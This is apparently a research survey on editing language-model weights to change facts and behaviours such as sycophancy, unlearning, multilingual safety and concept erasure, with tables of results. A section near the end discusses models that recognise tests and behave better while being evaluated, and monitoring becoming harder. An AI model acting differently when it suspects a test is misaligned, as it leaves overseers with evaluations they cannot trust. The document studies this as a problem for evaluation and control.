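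Tracing a single fact can give results too unstable to guide the choice of layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring edits, traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three different prompts and got layers 16, 12 and 20. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) investigates whether one fixed layer can do nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. It looks for such a layer by trial and error, then proposes a method that needs less computation and uses gradients to estimate how much each layer affects the edit.

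### Random heads and truthfulness

Hase and colleagues tested only short factual prompts and warn that results may differ for other kinds of knowledge. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness, which is closer to a behaviour. They wanted to make Alpaca-7B more truthful on TruthfulQA, the question set that Genadi and colleagues used for sycophancy. They trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and selected the 16 with the most accurate probes.

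Adding a simple steering vector at those 16 heads made the answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that the model's truthfulness depends on the selected heads.

Wang and Veitch argue that a fair comparison needs the best possible edit at each location, because a crude edit may fail for reasons unrelated to the location. They found good edits by training on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers with IPO, a close relative of DPO. For a chosen set of heads $S$ in a layer, the trained edit adds

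$$(a\cdot o)\sum_{h\in S}W_h b_h$$

to the residual stream, where $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in that layer, $W_h$ is the output matrix of head $h$, and training determines $a$ and the vectors $b_h$.

Training edits at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training them at all the heads, but 16 random heads often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then trained edits at 24 random heads, one at a time. Five of these heads each matched the full result, and none of the five had an accurate probe. The selected heads had only a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores.

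The edit writes through the chosen heads only, but its strength, $a\cdot o$, depends on every head in the layer. A random head may therefore succeed partly because the edit can use information from the other heads, so the experiment doesn't prove that each head would be enough alone. It does show that a successful edit is weak evidence about where a behaviour sits. The earlier pinpoint tuning results fit this, since training random heads gave most of the benefit of training selected ones. Gradient descent can apparently make up for a poor choice of location.

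### Erasing instead of overriding

An edit that overrides a fact or habit leaves the original in the weights, where later training might revive it. Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular information from a trained model, has tested whether choosing a better place to edit prevents this.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that the problem is with causal tracing rather than with localisation in general. By its account, tracing mostly finds components that extract a fact for the answer and misses those that look the fact up earlier, and edits to the extraction components are less robust. Its analysis of the weights confirms that tracing-based edits change a larger share of the extraction components, but that analysis relies on the paper's own classification of what each component does.

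Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing in advance which weights would store the information. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on text that included invented people's personal details. They divided the people into six groups and let training on each group's details change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. They could then check whether an unlearning method changed the weights that held the details.

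They measure precision as the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set shows more sign of the change than one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SimNPO, which trains the model against the unwanted answers with a loss similar to DPO's, removed email addresses from the smaller model's answers very well, but its precision was only 0.515. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, two methods that choose their location first, did no better. For comparison, the researchers let a simple gradient method change only the correct set of weights. Its precision was 0.915, and it removed the addresses slightly better than SimNPO did.

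They then tried to bring the addresses back by fine-tuning each model on other people's details and prompting it 200 times. The method with the correct weights leaked the fewest addresses, SimNPO leaked some, and the other two leaked many.

This is the best evidence that location matters, but it has limits. SimNPO resisted the attack equally well for numerical details such as phone numbers. More importantly, the researchers had forced the details into a known set of weights. Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary training may spread a memory much more widely, so there may be no small set to find. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) gives some evidence that location also matters in models trained in the usual way on images and text. It combined tracing with tests that transplant weights, and found that the layers it identified were important for forgetting one person without forgetting others.

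Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They put invented facts into Qwen2.5-7B through either the model's main weights or a LoRA addition. Their localisation score distinguished the two cases almost perfectly (0.981 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1). They then tried unlearning 36 facts both by updating the main weights and by updating the LoRA weights. Updating the LoRA weights worked better for 35 of them, so the better place to intervene matched where the fact was stored only 17 times, about as often as chance.

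The two studies measured different things. Qian and colleagues scored each model straight after unlearning and did not try to recover the facts. Hase and colleagues' test of suppressing facts had the same limitation. A poorly placed change may be enough to stop a model from giving an answer, but it may have to reach the weights that store the answer if it is to survive further training.

### Scoring the change instead of the location

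Qian and colleagues suggest choosing weights by what the planned update would do to them. Let $u$ be the direction of the update, and let $\nabla\ell_q$ be the gradient of a loss on examples of type $q$. If only the weights in group $g$ may change, a small step changes that loss roughly in proportion to

$$e_{g,q}=-\langle \nabla_g\ell_q,\;u_g\rangle.$$

The researchers calculate this for examples to forget ($F$), examples to retain ($R$), other behaviour to protect ($P$) and neutral text ($N$). They set up the losses so that a positive $e_{g,F}$ means useful forgetting and a positive $e_{g,R}$ or $e_{g,P}$ means damage. The score is

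$$s_g=\frac{e_{g,F}-d_g}{n_g+\epsilon}.$$

Here $d_g$ is the larger of the two damage figures, or zero if neither is positive, $n_g$ is the size of the effect on neutral text, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose changing one group causes 5 units of forgetting, 4 of damage and a neutral effect of 1, while changing another causes 3 units of forgetting, 1 of damage and a neutral effect of 0.5. Their scores are about 1 and 4, so the second group is the better choice despite causing less forgetting.

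The best weights to edit also depend on the training objective. When the researchers selected groups of weights for two similar unlearning objectives, only about a quarter of the groups in each set appeared in the other.

The results don't show that careful selection helps much, however. On Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the full method, which can also revise the selection partway through, beat ten other ways of choosing weights in 19 of 20 comparisons. But one of those ten, random selection, came within 0.01 of it under both objectives and did better than seven of the other nine. Small differences mean little because the figures combine separate sets of runs, but some localisation methods fell 0.1 to 0.3 short of the full method, which is worse than picking weights at random.

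### Skipping the search

Contrastive weight steering does without localisation altogether. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, fine-tune one copy of a model towards a trait and another copy towards its opposite. If the original weights are $\theta$ and the two copies end up with $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$, the edited model is

$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}}=\theta+k\,(\theta_+-\theta_-).$$

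A positive $k$ strengthens the trait and a negative $k$ weakens it. To reduce sycophancy, a developer would train one copy to go along with users and the other to maintain its position, then choose a negative $k$.

The subtraction matters because fine-tuning also teaches things unrelated to the trait, such as the usual length and format of the answers. Suppose fine-tuning changes two weights by $(2,1)$ in one copy and by $(2,-1)$ in the other. The difference is $(0,2)$, so the shared change to the first weight cancels out. An edit made from only one copy would keep that change.

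Fierro and Roger used weight steering to reduce sycophancy. They found that it often carried over to unfamiliar prompts better than activation steering did, and had a stronger effect before the model's general abilities began to decline. It also removed some of the sycophancy that arose as a side effect of fine-tuning a model for a particular task, while keeping the gains on that task.

The method needs two training runs and a search for a suitable $k$, so it saves less work than an edit computed by formula. Any accidental difference between the two datasets becomes part of the edit. If the sycophantic examples are longer, for instance, weakening sycophancy will probably also shorten the model's answers. The edit can alter every weight that fine-tuning changed, so a developer has no short list of components to inspect and has to test for side effects.

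### Copying 17 heads from an undamaged model

A second copy of a model can also help locate a behaviour. In 2026 a researcher tried to repair versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that had learned to give bad medical advice through LoRA fine-tuning. The researcher ran the damaged model and the original on the same prompt and copied activations from the original into the damaged one. The technique comes from work on function vectors, in which researchers copy the output of some attention heads from a prompt that demonstrates a task into an unrelated prompt, and the model then performs the task.

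The search divided Qwen into 1,008 parts: 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP layers. It kept the 200 parts that the harmful fine-tuning had changed most and tested each one alone. It then built a set one part at a time, rejecting any part that affected results on a science test too much. The final set was 17 attention heads, all in layers 12 to 19 of 28. Another language model then judged answers to 36 new medical questions without being told which method had produced them.

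| Qwen2.5-7B | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads copied from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| System prompt asking for caution | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Copying the heads almost restored the original model's behaviour, and accuracy on the science test stayed at 100%. In Llama, copying 14 parts raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original. The first attempt on Llama seemed to fail because it used a limit on side effects that suited Qwen but excluded nearly every useful part in Llama.

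As with stored facts, where the fault entered the model was a poor guide to where a repair would work. Ranking the model's parts by how much fine-tuning had changed them, and then by how much they mattered for the repair, gave a correlation of −0.17. The search also chose only attention heads, although the harmful fine-tuning had introduced the behaviour through the MLP layers.

This requires running both models side by side, and the researcher has not yet built a version that edits the weights. A developer who has the original model could use that instead, unless the fine-tuning also added something worth keeping. The tests were small and used a single random seed.

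The researcher also compared probes with causal tests on personality traits in a chat model. Probes were most accurate at layer 21 for sycophancy and at layer 20 for agreeableness and risk-seeking. But when the researcher damaged or removed components, the ones that mattered for sycophancy were mostly about six layers earlier, in the attention layers in the middle of the network. Someone who used the probes to choose where to edit would have picked layers that come after most of the relevant computation.

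Even the causal search gave only partial control. Switching off the 12 parts it selected reduced sycophantic choices from 97% to 78%, while the score on a control test fell from 98% to 95%. When the researcher removed the parts behind sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness together, the share of answers that matched a psychopathic personality rose from 9% to 35%. The parts that make a chat model agreeable may also suppress worse behaviour.

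### Dividing the weights differently

Heads, neurons and layers are convenient units because the model's design already separates them, but nothing in training forces each one to do a single job. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried to find better units by optimisation. The work comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

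$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta,$$

where each piece is a matrix of rank one and $\Delta$ is a small remainder. For an input $x$, a piece computes the number $v_c\cdot x$ and writes that multiple of $u_c$. The vector $v_c$ therefore determines what the piece responds to, and $u_c$ determines what it writes.

There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this, so Braun and colleagues look for pieces that each matter on as few inputs as possible. A second neural network estimates the importance $g_c$ of every piece at every token, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a number between $g_c$ and 1 and penalises any resulting change in the model's predictions. A piece with importance 1 is therefore left unchanged, while one with importance 0 can be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1 and the output should stay the same.

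Some of these multipliers are random, while others come from a search for the most damaging combination. The search helps avoid overlooking pieces whose effects cancel out. If one piece adds 3 to an answer's score and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so both would seem irrelevant in a simple ablation test. Removing only one changes the score by 3, so both count as important under the stricter test.

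Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, but the decomposition used only 9,972. About 205 of those mattered at a typical token. Many pieces respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as opening brackets or the word "it". Most pieces in the attention layers spread over several heads. Of the three attention behaviours the researchers traced in detail, two were spread over several heads and one was mostly in a single head. If larger models are similar, searching one head at a time may often find only fragments of a mechanism.

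Their pronoun example shows how misleading a short list of components can be. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six components switched on, the probability rises to 0.895, but a damaging combination of the supposedly irrelevant components pushes it below 0.0005. Under the stricter test, 150 components matter for this one word.

The decomposition is still rough. When Braun and colleagues kept only the pieces marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original did roughly a tenth of the way through training. A long enough search for damaging combinations also broke the decomposition completely.

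### Editing an emoticon

If the pieces are real mechanisms, changing one should have a predictable effect. Braun and colleagues found a piece in the third layer's MLP that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to the same character elsewhere. They kept its $v_c$ and replaced $u_c$ with a multiple of the output vector for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

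They compared this with LoRA applied to the same matrix. The LoRA training rewarded the model for predicting "o" after the start of an emoticon and penalised changes to its other predictions in the surrounding text. With 10 examples, LoRA disturbed predictions in the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but predictions elsewhere more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the manual edit did.

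Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the edit's side effects as about as low as fine-tuning's, but acknowledges a gap in performance. Braun and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose emoticons on the grounds that the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to them. They used the first method they tried for changing the piece, so a better calculation might close some of the gap.

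### Removing German with one number

In August 2026 a member of the same team used gradient descent to rescale existing pieces, again in the 67-million-parameter model. The aim was to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving English. The most successful version trained a single number, $m$, which multiplied one piece in the last attention layer:

$$W_{\mathrm{new}}=W+(m-1)\,u_cv_c^{\top}.$$

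At $m=1$ nothing changes, and at $m=0$ the piece disappears. The best results came from negative values, which reverse what the piece writes.

The researcher counted German as removed when the model predicted it no better than by guessing evenly among the 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary, which gives a loss of about 10.8 (ln 50,277). Training the single number removed German with about 4 tokens of German text and raised the loss on English by less than 0.1. LoRA on every matrix needed 32 tokens to do as well, at both rank 1 and rank 4.

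The training penalised damage to English but not to other languages, which the researcher had forgotten to include. The LoRA versions often ruined French, Spanish and Italian as well as German. An earlier version of the edit, which rescaled 16 pieces, did much the same. Automatically generated labels showed that most of those pieces responded to foreign languages in general and only one to German alone. Rescaling only that piece left French and Spanish almost untouched.

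The edit still damaged Italian. A closer look at the texts that activated the piece suggested that it wasn't purely German, so the label was wrong. Labels had helped the researcher find and fix one side effect, but this error caused another.

The researcher also applied LoRA only to the matrix that contained the German piece. This needed less German text than LoRA on the whole model, but more than the single-number edit. It did large damage to French, Spanish and Italian, and some to English. Knowing the right matrix was therefore not enough to control the side effects, and the edit also had to be limited to one direction of change within that matrix.

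The figure of 4 tokens overstates the saving, and the researcher says the comparison is in a sense cheating. The decomposition had already learned from a large amount of text that included German, and the labels came from looking at examples that activated each piece. LoRA started without any of this. A developer who decomposed a model once and then made many edits would see a real saving, but the work of decomposing the model would have to be spread over all those edits. It is also unclear whether the advantage comes from splitting the weights, because the test didn't include an edit based on sparse autoencoder features, which would have had a similar head start.

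Rescaling can only strengthen, weaken or reverse something the model already does. That might be enough to correct sycophancy, if a decomposition found pieces that produce deference to the user and little else. The model in these tests can barely write coherent text, so we can't infer from it whether such pieces exist in a chatbot.

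## What would make a weight edit reliable enough for a deployed model?

Researchers usually test a weight edit on one small model, in English, soon after computing it. Users of a deployed model rephrase their requests, write in other languages and hold long conversations, while its developers continue to train and edit it. Published remedies reduce most of the resulting problems but do not eliminate them. An edited model can also keep its score on multiple-choice questions while its writing becomes much worse, so developers should read its output before releasing it, and keep the original weights.

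### Other wordings and other languages

An edit carries over to a new prompt only if that prompt produces activations similar to those used to calculate the edit. Edits to moral judgements made with ROME mostly failed when Ripa and Davies reworded the action, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' honesty edit left two of four models less honest in conversations of several turns. Translating the prompt is a harder test because it changes nearly every word.

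Safety training often works best in English. Llama-3.2-1B gave unsafe answers to 6 of 313 harmful requests in English, and to 179 of the same requests in Bengali. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) tried to extend the English behaviour to other languages with a single calculation.

They first looked for safety neurons, the MLP neurons whose activity differs most between harmful and harmless requests. Amplifying the English safety neurons made answers safer in several languages, but the improvement varied widely. Languages with little training data shared few safety neurons with English, so amplifying the English ones often strengthened the wrong pattern.

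The edit instead changes the weights that feed these neurons. Its target for a harmful request in Bengali is the activity that the English version of the request produces. Let each row of $X$ be the layer's input for a harmful request in the other language, each row of $H$ its input for a harmless request, and $D$ the gap between the target activity and the current one. The edit $\Delta$ minimises

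$$\|X\Delta-D\|^2+\gamma\,\|H\Delta\|^2+\lambda\,\|\Delta\|^2.$$

The first term closes the gap, the second penalises changes on harmless requests, and the third keeps the edit small. Liang and colleagues also limit the rank of $\Delta$, though ranks from 4 to 512 gave nearly the same results. Without that limit, the solution is the transpose of MEMIT's formula, with harmless requests in place of old facts.

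Suppose a harmful request gives the input $(1,1)$, a harmless request gives $(0,1)$, and the neuron's activity should rise by 2 for harmful requests only. With $\gamma=1$ and a negligible $\lambda$, the best edit is $(2,0)$, which raises the activity by 2 for harmful requests and leaves it unchanged for harmless ones. If harmless requests also gave $(1,1)$, the best edit would raise the activity by 1 for both.

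The researchers compared the edit with MPO, a form of preference training meant to make the reward gap between good and bad answers in other languages match the gap in English. The table gives the share of unsafe answers, averaged over English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Bengali and Hebrew.

| Model | Original | Edit | MPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.5% | 19.8% | 21.1% | 15.6% |
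| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.5% | 8.2% | 10.3% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 61.6% | 47.3% | 33.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 22.7% | 12.2% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.0% | 15.1% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% | 1.3% |

The edit did better than MPO on the two Llama models and worse on all five Qwen models. Adding the edit to MPO helped on six of the seven models and made no real difference on the seventh.

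Some failures don't show up in the averages. The edit reduced Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe answers in Bengali only from 98 to 60, while MPO reduced them to 25. In Hebrew, both Llama models gave slightly more unsafe answers after the edit, rising from 109 to 115 in one and from 39 to 46 in the other. The test used new requests but no new languages, because the researchers had computed the edit from translations into the target languages. A developer would therefore need examples in every language that matters and would have to check each language separately.

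Even the form of a question can change how complete an edit looks. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) tested methods that make a model forget a concept, such as Harry Potter or the Second World War. After a method called CRISP, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 4.8% of open questions about the erased concept. When it could choose from four options, it was right 36.9% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

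### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

How well the penalty on harmless requests protects a model depends on which examples the researchers choose. Liang and colleagues used two sets of anchor examples. Leaving out one set lowered Llama-3.2-1B's score on school mathematics from 18.4% to 11.0%. Leaving out the other lowered the score to 0.1% and raised the share of unsafe answers across languages to 68.6%, more than double that of the unedited model.

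With both sets, scores in mathematics and general knowledge mostly stayed close to their original levels. But those two tests don't measure whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests or write badly. Si and colleagues measured both problems for other methods that need no training, on four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Of these methods, activation steering is the closest to weight editing, but an edit should share its side effects only to the extent that it changes the activations in the same way.

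The table shows some of their results for Mistral-7B. A language model graded the writing out of 10, and the jailbreak column gives the success rate of one automated attack.

| Method | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Writing | MMLU (knowledge) | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 9% | 8.2 | 55.6% | 78% |
| System prompt about safety | 90% | 23% | 7.8 | 52.1% | 10% |
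| Steering towards refusal | 75% | 19% | 5.6 | 55.6% | 39% |
| Steering aimed at sycophancy | 79% | 18% | 1.7 | 55.6% | 33% |
| Steering aimed at bias | 51% | 4% | 5.1 | 56.5% | 84% |

Steering aimed at sycophancy ruined the model's writing but left its MMLU score unchanged. The score was also identical for both refusal and sycophancy steering in two of the other models, so the steering may not have been active when the models answered the multiple-choice questions. A developer who checked only MMLU would have approved a model that could barely answer a request.

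Fixing one fault sometimes made another worse. Steering against sycophancy lowered accuracy on a test of social bias from 86.7% to 68.7%. Steering against bias raised that accuracy to 89.3% but made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. In Mistral-7B, two of the steering methods doubled refusals of harmless requests, although Si and colleagues conclude that steering makes models harder to jailbreak without significantly increasing refusals.

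They also tried eight combinations of a prompt, a steering method and a change to how the model picks its next word, but none improved all three of safety, truthfulness and bias. They advise developers to choose a method based on their access to the model, the one or two behaviours that matter most and the computing power available. They recommend combining only methods that have proved stable together, and warn that settings often fail to transfer from one model family or version to another.

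### One edit after another

Developers who correct failures as users report them will edit the same model many times. Tests of stored facts are a poor measure of the damage these edits cause, since Suresh and Hariharan's AlphaEdit models scored well on them but wrote incoherently. A better test is to evaluate answers that the model writes itself.

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, which compares ways to erase 11 concepts, including guns, uranium and baseball. MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit one fact at a time, so erasing uranium with either method means editing every fact about it stored in the model. The models generated answers of up to 200 tokens, and another model graded them.

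The comparison also included two training methods, RMU and ELM, and the researchers' own weight edit, PISCES. For every concept, the researchers tried 100 settings of each method and kept the best. Each table cell gives the score as a percentage of the original model's, first for Gemma-2-2B and then for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Erased concept | Related topics | General knowledge | Writing | Erased concept after retraining |
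|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16 / 25 | 38 / 59 | 57 / 93 | 50 / 89 | 52 / 101 |
| AlphaEdit | 25 / 74 | 40 / 77 | 57 / 81 | 76 / 81 | 80 / 102 |
| ELM | 15 / 21 | 54 / 71 | 89 / 98 | 99 / 98 | 85 / 103 |
| RMU | 22 / 8 | 77 / 87 | 92 / 99 | 99 / 99 | 79 / 93 |
| PISCES | 14 / 8 | 84 / 88 | 97 / 99 | 99 / 99 | 52 / 65 |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit cut Gemma's general knowledge score by over 40% and its score on related topics by around 60%. The writing scores are less certain; MEMIT's score of 50 on Gemma has a margin of error of about 26 points.

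The number of edits is probably not the only cause. Both methods were designed to replace one fact with another, not to erase a whole concept, and Gemma-2's architecture seems to cause trouble for AlphaEdit in particular.

PISCES avoids long lists of facts by editing features. It uses a sparse autoencoder to write the output vector of each MLP neuron as a sum of features,

$$v_i\approx\sum_f m_f\,w_f,$$

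where $w_f$ is the direction of feature $f$ and $m_f$ its strength. It finds features that promote words related to the concept, gives them a negative strength in the neurons that express them most strongly, and writes the new vectors into the weights.

Errors also accumulate with this method, because the autoencoder reproduces each vector with a small error. Gemma tended to retain less general knowledge when erasing a concept required more features (a correlation of −0.64 over the 11 concepts). The researchers erased each concept separately, so the averages don't show what would happen to a model that lost all 11.

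Even two edits can interfere with each other. In the ProFS example, removing the direction $u=(0.6,0.8)$ turned the output $(5,0)$ into $(3.2,-2.4)$. A second edit that removes the direction $(1,0)$ turns this into $(0,-2.4)$, whose component along $u$ is $-2.4\times0.8=-1.92$ instead of zero, so the second edit partly undoes the first.

The remedy for this kind of edit is to keep a list of every direction to remove and compute one combined edit from the original weights. MEMIT can likewise edit a batch of facts in one calculation. Neither approach helps if the combined edit removes too much of what the model needs.

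### Knowledge that comes back

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken an edit by accident, as it did with AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2. Edits meant to erase knowledge must meet a stricter standard, because someone may deliberately try to recover it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues retrained the edited models on text about the erased concept, after removing anything that answered the test questions. If a model could then answer those questions, the knowledge had presumably remained in its weights.

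Retraining restored much of the accuracy that the edits had removed. After PISCES, Gemma recovered to 52% of its original accuracy and Llama to 65%. After the other four methods, Llama recovered to at least 93%. On Gemma, MEMIT limited recovery as well as PISCES did, but only by damaging the whole model.

Suslik and colleagues think that some knowledge survives because most methods edit only the MLP layers. A model also stores an input vector for every token, called its embedding, and the embedding of "Hogwarts" probably carries information about Harry Potter before any layer has run. Their method, EMBER, breaks these vectors into features that small groups of tokens share, then picks the features that belong to the concept. The new embedding of token $t$ is

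$$x_t-\delta\sum_{i\in F}Y_{i,t}\,z_i,$$

where $F$ is the set of concept features, $z_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $Y_{i,t}$ its strength in that token. At $\delta=1$ the edit subtracts exactly the part that the features account for. Subtracting more often worked better.

Adding EMBER to other methods made erasure last longer. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the erased concepts. Its accuracy started at 84.4%.

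| Method | After erasure | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU and EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP and EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| Feature removal in MLPs and EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

RMU initially appeared to remove the knowledge completely, with accuracy of 22.8%, no better than guessing, but retraining restored most of it. Adding EMBER barely changed the initial score but reduced the accuracy recovered through retraining by a third. After retraining, the full combination in the last row scored 10 points above guessing.

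The improvement on Gemma-2-2B was smaller. EMBER lowered post-retraining accuracy from 56% to 47% for RMU and from 55% to 42% for CRISP. The full combination ended at about 44%.

EMBER's edits were fairly precise. They changed at most 174 tokens per concept in Llama, about 0.14% of the vocabulary, and Gemma could still describe Prince Harry after the researchers erased Harry Potter. But after they erased Valentine's Day from Llama, a request for a romantic film sent the model into a repetitive loop. Most of the incoherent answers involved tokens closely tied to the erased concept. All of the edited tokens were English, so a user might still reach the concept in another language.

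Neither study tested a behaviour such as sycophancy. Developers have more reason to fear that the reward in their own next round of training will make a chatbot flatter users again than that someone will deliberately retrain it to do so.

### Larger models, reasoning models and agents

A method tested on small models can behave differently in a larger one. One steering method that Si and colleagues tested, meant to increase truthfulness, barely affected the writing quality of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-70B, it cut the writing score from 8.95 to 1.0 and refusals of harmful requests from 88% to zero, while the MMLU score fell by only two points. The researchers used a slightly different setting for the larger model, so the result may reflect poor tuning more than size.

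*Model Surgery* reduced toxicity in Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, by editing its weights. A developer of a leading commercial model would have to extrapolate from that result, often to a model with a different design.

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to a few of them. An edit to one expert affects only the tokens that the router sends there, so it may not work on a new phrasing whose tokens go to other experts. If a layer has 64 experts, an edit that removes a direction from the MLP output may have to change 64 matrices instead of one.

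Protecting ordinary abilities also takes more data. If the router picks 8 of the 64 experts for each token, each expert processes an eighth of the tokens on average, so identifying the directions that ordinary text uses in one expert takes about eight times as much text. An edit in an early layer can also change which experts the later routers pick.

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives a small fault in an edit more chances to cause an error. If an edit had a 1 in 10,000 chance of derailing the text at each token, a 100-token answer would go wrong about 1% of the time, and a 5,000-token chain of thought about 39%. The model may also reason its way back to a fact or habit that the edit suppressed in short answers.

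Chat examples also differ from what an agent encounters in use, because much of what it reads comes from files, websites and tools. Anthropic's safety training on chat carried over poorly to models with tools. An edit computed from chat prompts could fail for the same reason, so its examples should include the kinds of task the agent will do.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than it does with users. Developers then rely more on monitoring after release, often by having a second AI read the model's actions and reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs, from the institute's tests of unreleased models, that several properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. An edit that passes its tests but fails in use may therefore be harder to catch.

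A clean test result proves less if the model suspects it is being tested. If a model fails on a share $p$ of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. No failures in 300 tests would therefore rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. But if the model recognises 90% of the cases as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 30 are informative, and the failure rate in ordinary use could be nearly 10%.

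Making test cases look like ordinary use helps, for example by basing them on real conversations that users have agreed to share. This becomes harder as models get better at distinguishing tests from ordinary use.

Weight edits have an advantage here because developers can verify part of the change by arithmetic. After a projection edit, the edited matrix can't write along the removed direction, even if the model can detect that it is being tested. FORGE's certificates also hold regardless of how the model behaves under testing, but they cover only particular inputs. Neither guarantee shows that the unwanted behaviour has gone, since other components may still produce it.

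### A patch that developers can withdraw

If a weight edit might fail after release, a developer may prefer a correction that leaves the weights unchanged. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such correction, a patch of 50 learned vectors placed before the user's text. The model processes these vectors like word embeddings, although they need not match any real word. A developer can withdraw the patch by no longer adding the vectors.

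The patch starts as either the embeddings of a short safety instruction or random vectors. It is first trained to make the model imitate the answers of a safer reference model. DPO then refines it, with the safer model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected. The researchers drop pairs in which the two answers differ little in safety or the preferred answer is itself unsafe.

On Llama-2-7B, the patch came close to LoRA.

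| Method | Numbers learned | Fall in toxicity | Training time | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | 0.2 million | 69% | 1.7 hours | 2.5% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 69% | 2.0 hours | 22.5% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 73% | 2.3 hours | 24% |

A developer can avoid LoRA's delay by adding its matrices to the weights before release, so the difference in running time matters less than it seems. The prefix worked much better than an ordinary prompt asking for safe responses, which helped only slightly. In the researchers' experiment on combining patches, however, the toxicity patch alone cut average maximum toxicity by only about half, from 0.84 to 0.41.

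Patches also interfere with one another. Arif and colleagues combined a patch against toxicity with one against gender bias. The toxicity patch alone reduced the share of prompts that led to toxic text from 100% to 43%, but averaging the two patches brought it back to 100%. Freezing the toxicity patch and training a second one beside it gave 83%, even though half the new training examples were about toxicity. The best combination was a single patch trained first on toxicity and then on bias, again with toxicity examples mixed in. It gave 58% and almost eliminated explicit gender bias.

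The paper's conclusion describes simple concatenation as a way to combine patches, but these figures provide little evidence that it works. A developer with several failures to fix would probably do better to train one patch on all of them.

The method also needs a safer model to imitate. That model can come from another model family, and the developer needs only its answers, but if every available model shares the failure, there may be nothing to imitate. Anyone who runs the deployed model on their own computer can leave out the prefix, so the method is unsuitable for protecting against people who want the harmful behaviour.

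### Agents that diagnose and repair

Finding a fault, choosing an edit and testing it all take expert time. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda published at Oxford in January 2026, describes a planned system in which an AI agent would do most of this work.

In the agenda's main example, a doctor asks a medical model whether a patient should have surgery and then asks which factors influenced the answer. A second model, the investigator, is trained to answer questions about the first model's activations. It reports that the patient's hair colour was one of them. The doctor replies that hair colour should not matter, and the agent uses this feedback to repair the medical model.

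The agent chooses among tools such as steering, erasing a concept and fine-tuning by trying several on held-out cases and measuring how often each one fixes the problem and what else changes. After the doctor approves the choice, the agent makes the change permanent and tests it again, including checking for the old behaviour in a new form. For example, a model that no longer relies too much on a patient's age might start using the date of birth instead.

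One proposed repair is to train the medical model until the investigator answers "no" when asked whether hair colour influences the decision. The same investigator then helps to verify the repair. This is risky because training can change the investigator's answer without changing the decision. The agenda's other tests would guard against this, especially if the agent compared decisions about patients who differed only in hair colour.

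Barez expects such repairs to resist retraining better than RLHF does, reasoning that a model can't perform a behaviour once the components needed for it are gone. Results from PISCES, one of the agenda's listed tools, support the comparison with other methods more than they support this explanation, since retraining still restored half to two thirds of the original accuracy.

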